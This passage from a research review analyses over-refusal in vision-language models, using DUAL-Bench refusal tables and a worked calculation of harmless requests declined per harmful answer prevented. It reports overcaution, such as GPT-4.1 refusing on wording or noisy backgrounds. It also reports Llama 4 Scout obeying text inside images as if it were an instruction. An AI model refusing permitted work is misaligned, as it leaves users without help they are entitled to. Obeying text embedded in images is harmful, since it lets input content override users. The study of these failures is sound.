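DUAL-Bench, in which models describe pictures of written instructions, shows how much over-refusal can differ between finished models. For each harmful instruction, Ren and colleagues made a harmless one with similar wording and the same layout, such as a question about baking a cake instead of one about building a bomb. A safe completion is a description with a warning.

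| Model | Refused, harmless text | Refused, harmful text | Safe completion, harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 70.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.7% | 70.3% | 0.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4% | 41.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.3% | 20.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 0.1% | 14.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 13.9% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the pictures with harmful text and almost none of those with harmless text, so it was reacting to the words, not the layout. GPT-5, from the same developer, refused 2.8%. Safe completions apparently count as refusals too, so GPT-5-Nano's 14.5% were mostly descriptions with a warning, while nearly all of GPT-4.1's refusals gave the user nothing useful.

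Some of these refusals did not come from caution. Ren and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout often treated text in the picture as its instruction, even when the text was harmless. More borderline examples about dangerous subjects might not fix this, because the model needs examples that teach the difference between describing a written instruction and obeying it.

Some refusals also depended on irrelevant features of the image. Adding a noisy background raised GPT-4.1's refusal rate from 70% to 82%. Ren and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model on noisy attack images, which would make noise another shortcut, but they have no direct evidence. Training data that contains altered images should also include harmless requests with similarly altered images.

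DUAL-Bench compares finished models whose training data is mostly secret, so it can't show which data caused the differences. Running it on LLaVA before and after VLGuard training would be more informative, because it would show whether the model can still describe a picture of harmful text or now refuses whenever it sees one.

### What one percentage point means in use

Test sets often contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but real users mostly ask harmless questions. Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. Raising the over-refusal rate by one percentage point blocks 999 more harmless requests, while lowering the ASR by one point prevents one harmful answer. Even a model that refused every harmful prompt and only 1% of the harmless ones would refuse 1,099 prompts, 91% of them harmless.

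If $h$ is the share of harmful prompts, and a change in the training data lowers the ASR by $\Delta a$ and raises over-refusal by $\Delta r$, then the number of harmless requests declined for each harmful answer prevented is

$$\frac{(1-h)\,\Delta r}{h\,\Delta a}$$

With the same 100,000 prompts, if a training mix lowers the ASR by 50 points and raises over-refusal by one point, the model refuses about 20 more harmless requests for each harmful answer prevented. In the HoliSafe experiment, a model trained without the 10,000 ordinary examples would give 5 fewer harmful answers but refuse about 700 more harmless requests, or 140 for each harmful answer prevented. This assumes that HoliSafe's test prompts resemble real ones.

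Over-refusal rates from XSTest or MOSSBench apply only to prompts that look harmful, because those tests contain no other kind. Suppose 1,000 of the 99,900 harmless prompts look harmful and the model answers the rest normally. By Zong and colleagues' figures, LLaVA would decline 584 of them after training on VLGuard alone, compared with 192 after training on the mix with LLaVA data. Training on VLGuard alone would also produce 6 fewer harmful answers, which works out to about 65 extra refusals for each harmful answer avoided. Applying the XSTest rates to all harmless prompts would overstate the extra refusals a hundredfold. A developer therefore needs to estimate how many borderline prompts users send.

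A general loss of answer quality affects the whole service. If accuracy on harmless prompts falls by one percentage point, 999 more answers are wrong, and users may not notice these errors as easily as they would a refusal. So a training mix that causes a few more refusals of borderline prompts can be better for users than one that makes ordinary answers slightly worse.

### Severe harms

The acceptable number of refusals depends on the harm they prevent. Few people would accept 140 refusals to prevent one insulting caption, but many would accept thousands to prevent one answer that helped someone build a weapon that could kill large numbers of people. Ren and colleagues similarly suggest that models should answer legitimate expert questions in medicine but be more cautious about serious crime.

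Harmful requests may also be more common within a dangerous subject than in general use. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 prompts concern dangerous pathogens and 10 of those are harmful. A model that refused all 200 would reject 190 harmless requests, or 19 for each harmful one. However, those 190 could include requests from doctors and vaccine researchers, for whom a refusal may have serious consequences. The refusals would also prevent less harm if the information were easy to find elsewhere or if users could get around them by rewording their requests.

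Developers therefore need to choose the balance of the training mix separately for each subject. They can include many helpful borderline examples about kitchen knives, medicines and historical photographs, and fewer about pathogens. They can't control each subject fully independently, because refusals learned from one kind of harm partly carry over to others, as they did between direct harm and stereotypes in the grounding experiments. This is why they have to measure over-refusal by subject after training, since a single average could hide that a model refuses most medical questions.

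### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Several comparisons suggest that reducing over-refusal makes models less safe. *CSR-Bench* (2026) tested 16 VLMs on prompts that require combining image and text, and found a clear trade-off between reducing over-refusal and keeping answers safe and non-discriminatory. It also suggests that some apparent safety gains come from a tendency to refuse. Palaskar and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they changed Gemini-1.5's instructions. Geng and colleagues tried four ways of correcting both unsafe answers and needless refusals. Some worked, but they made the models less useful in general.

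These results show that current models face a trade-off, but better data may still reduce it. Unlike a change of instruction, training can teach a model something new about which requests are harmful. Rule-based rewards in *SafeGRPO* made Qwen3-VL safer while its refusal rate on MOSSBench stayed at about 20%, and Ding and colleagues improved safety on images without measurable harm to general ability.

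MOSSBench also has harmful counterparts to its harmless prompts, which help to separate better judgement from general caution. After Shayegani and colleagues' training, VisionReasoner refused 80.3% of the harmful prompts, up from 48.0%, and 13.0% of the harmless ones, up from 2.3%. The gap between the two rates grew from 46 to 67 points. For Qwen3-VL, which was more cautious to begin with, the gap grew only from 58.5 to 60.5 points, so most of the change was a general shift towards refusing. The data seems to have improved judgement most in the model that was least cautious at the start, and the gains may be smaller for models that already have extensive safety training.

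Better training data also can't teach a model to tell identical requests apart. Suppose people send a photograph of a locked bicycle and ask how to get the lock off. Most have lost their key, but one in fifty is a thief. The model receives the same picture and words each time, so refusing turns away 49 owners for every thief. Training can still teach it to suggest, for example, a locksmith or the manufacturer's replacement-key service, which helps the owners and is of little use to the thief. The training data would need to include such answers, not just flat refusals and full instructions.
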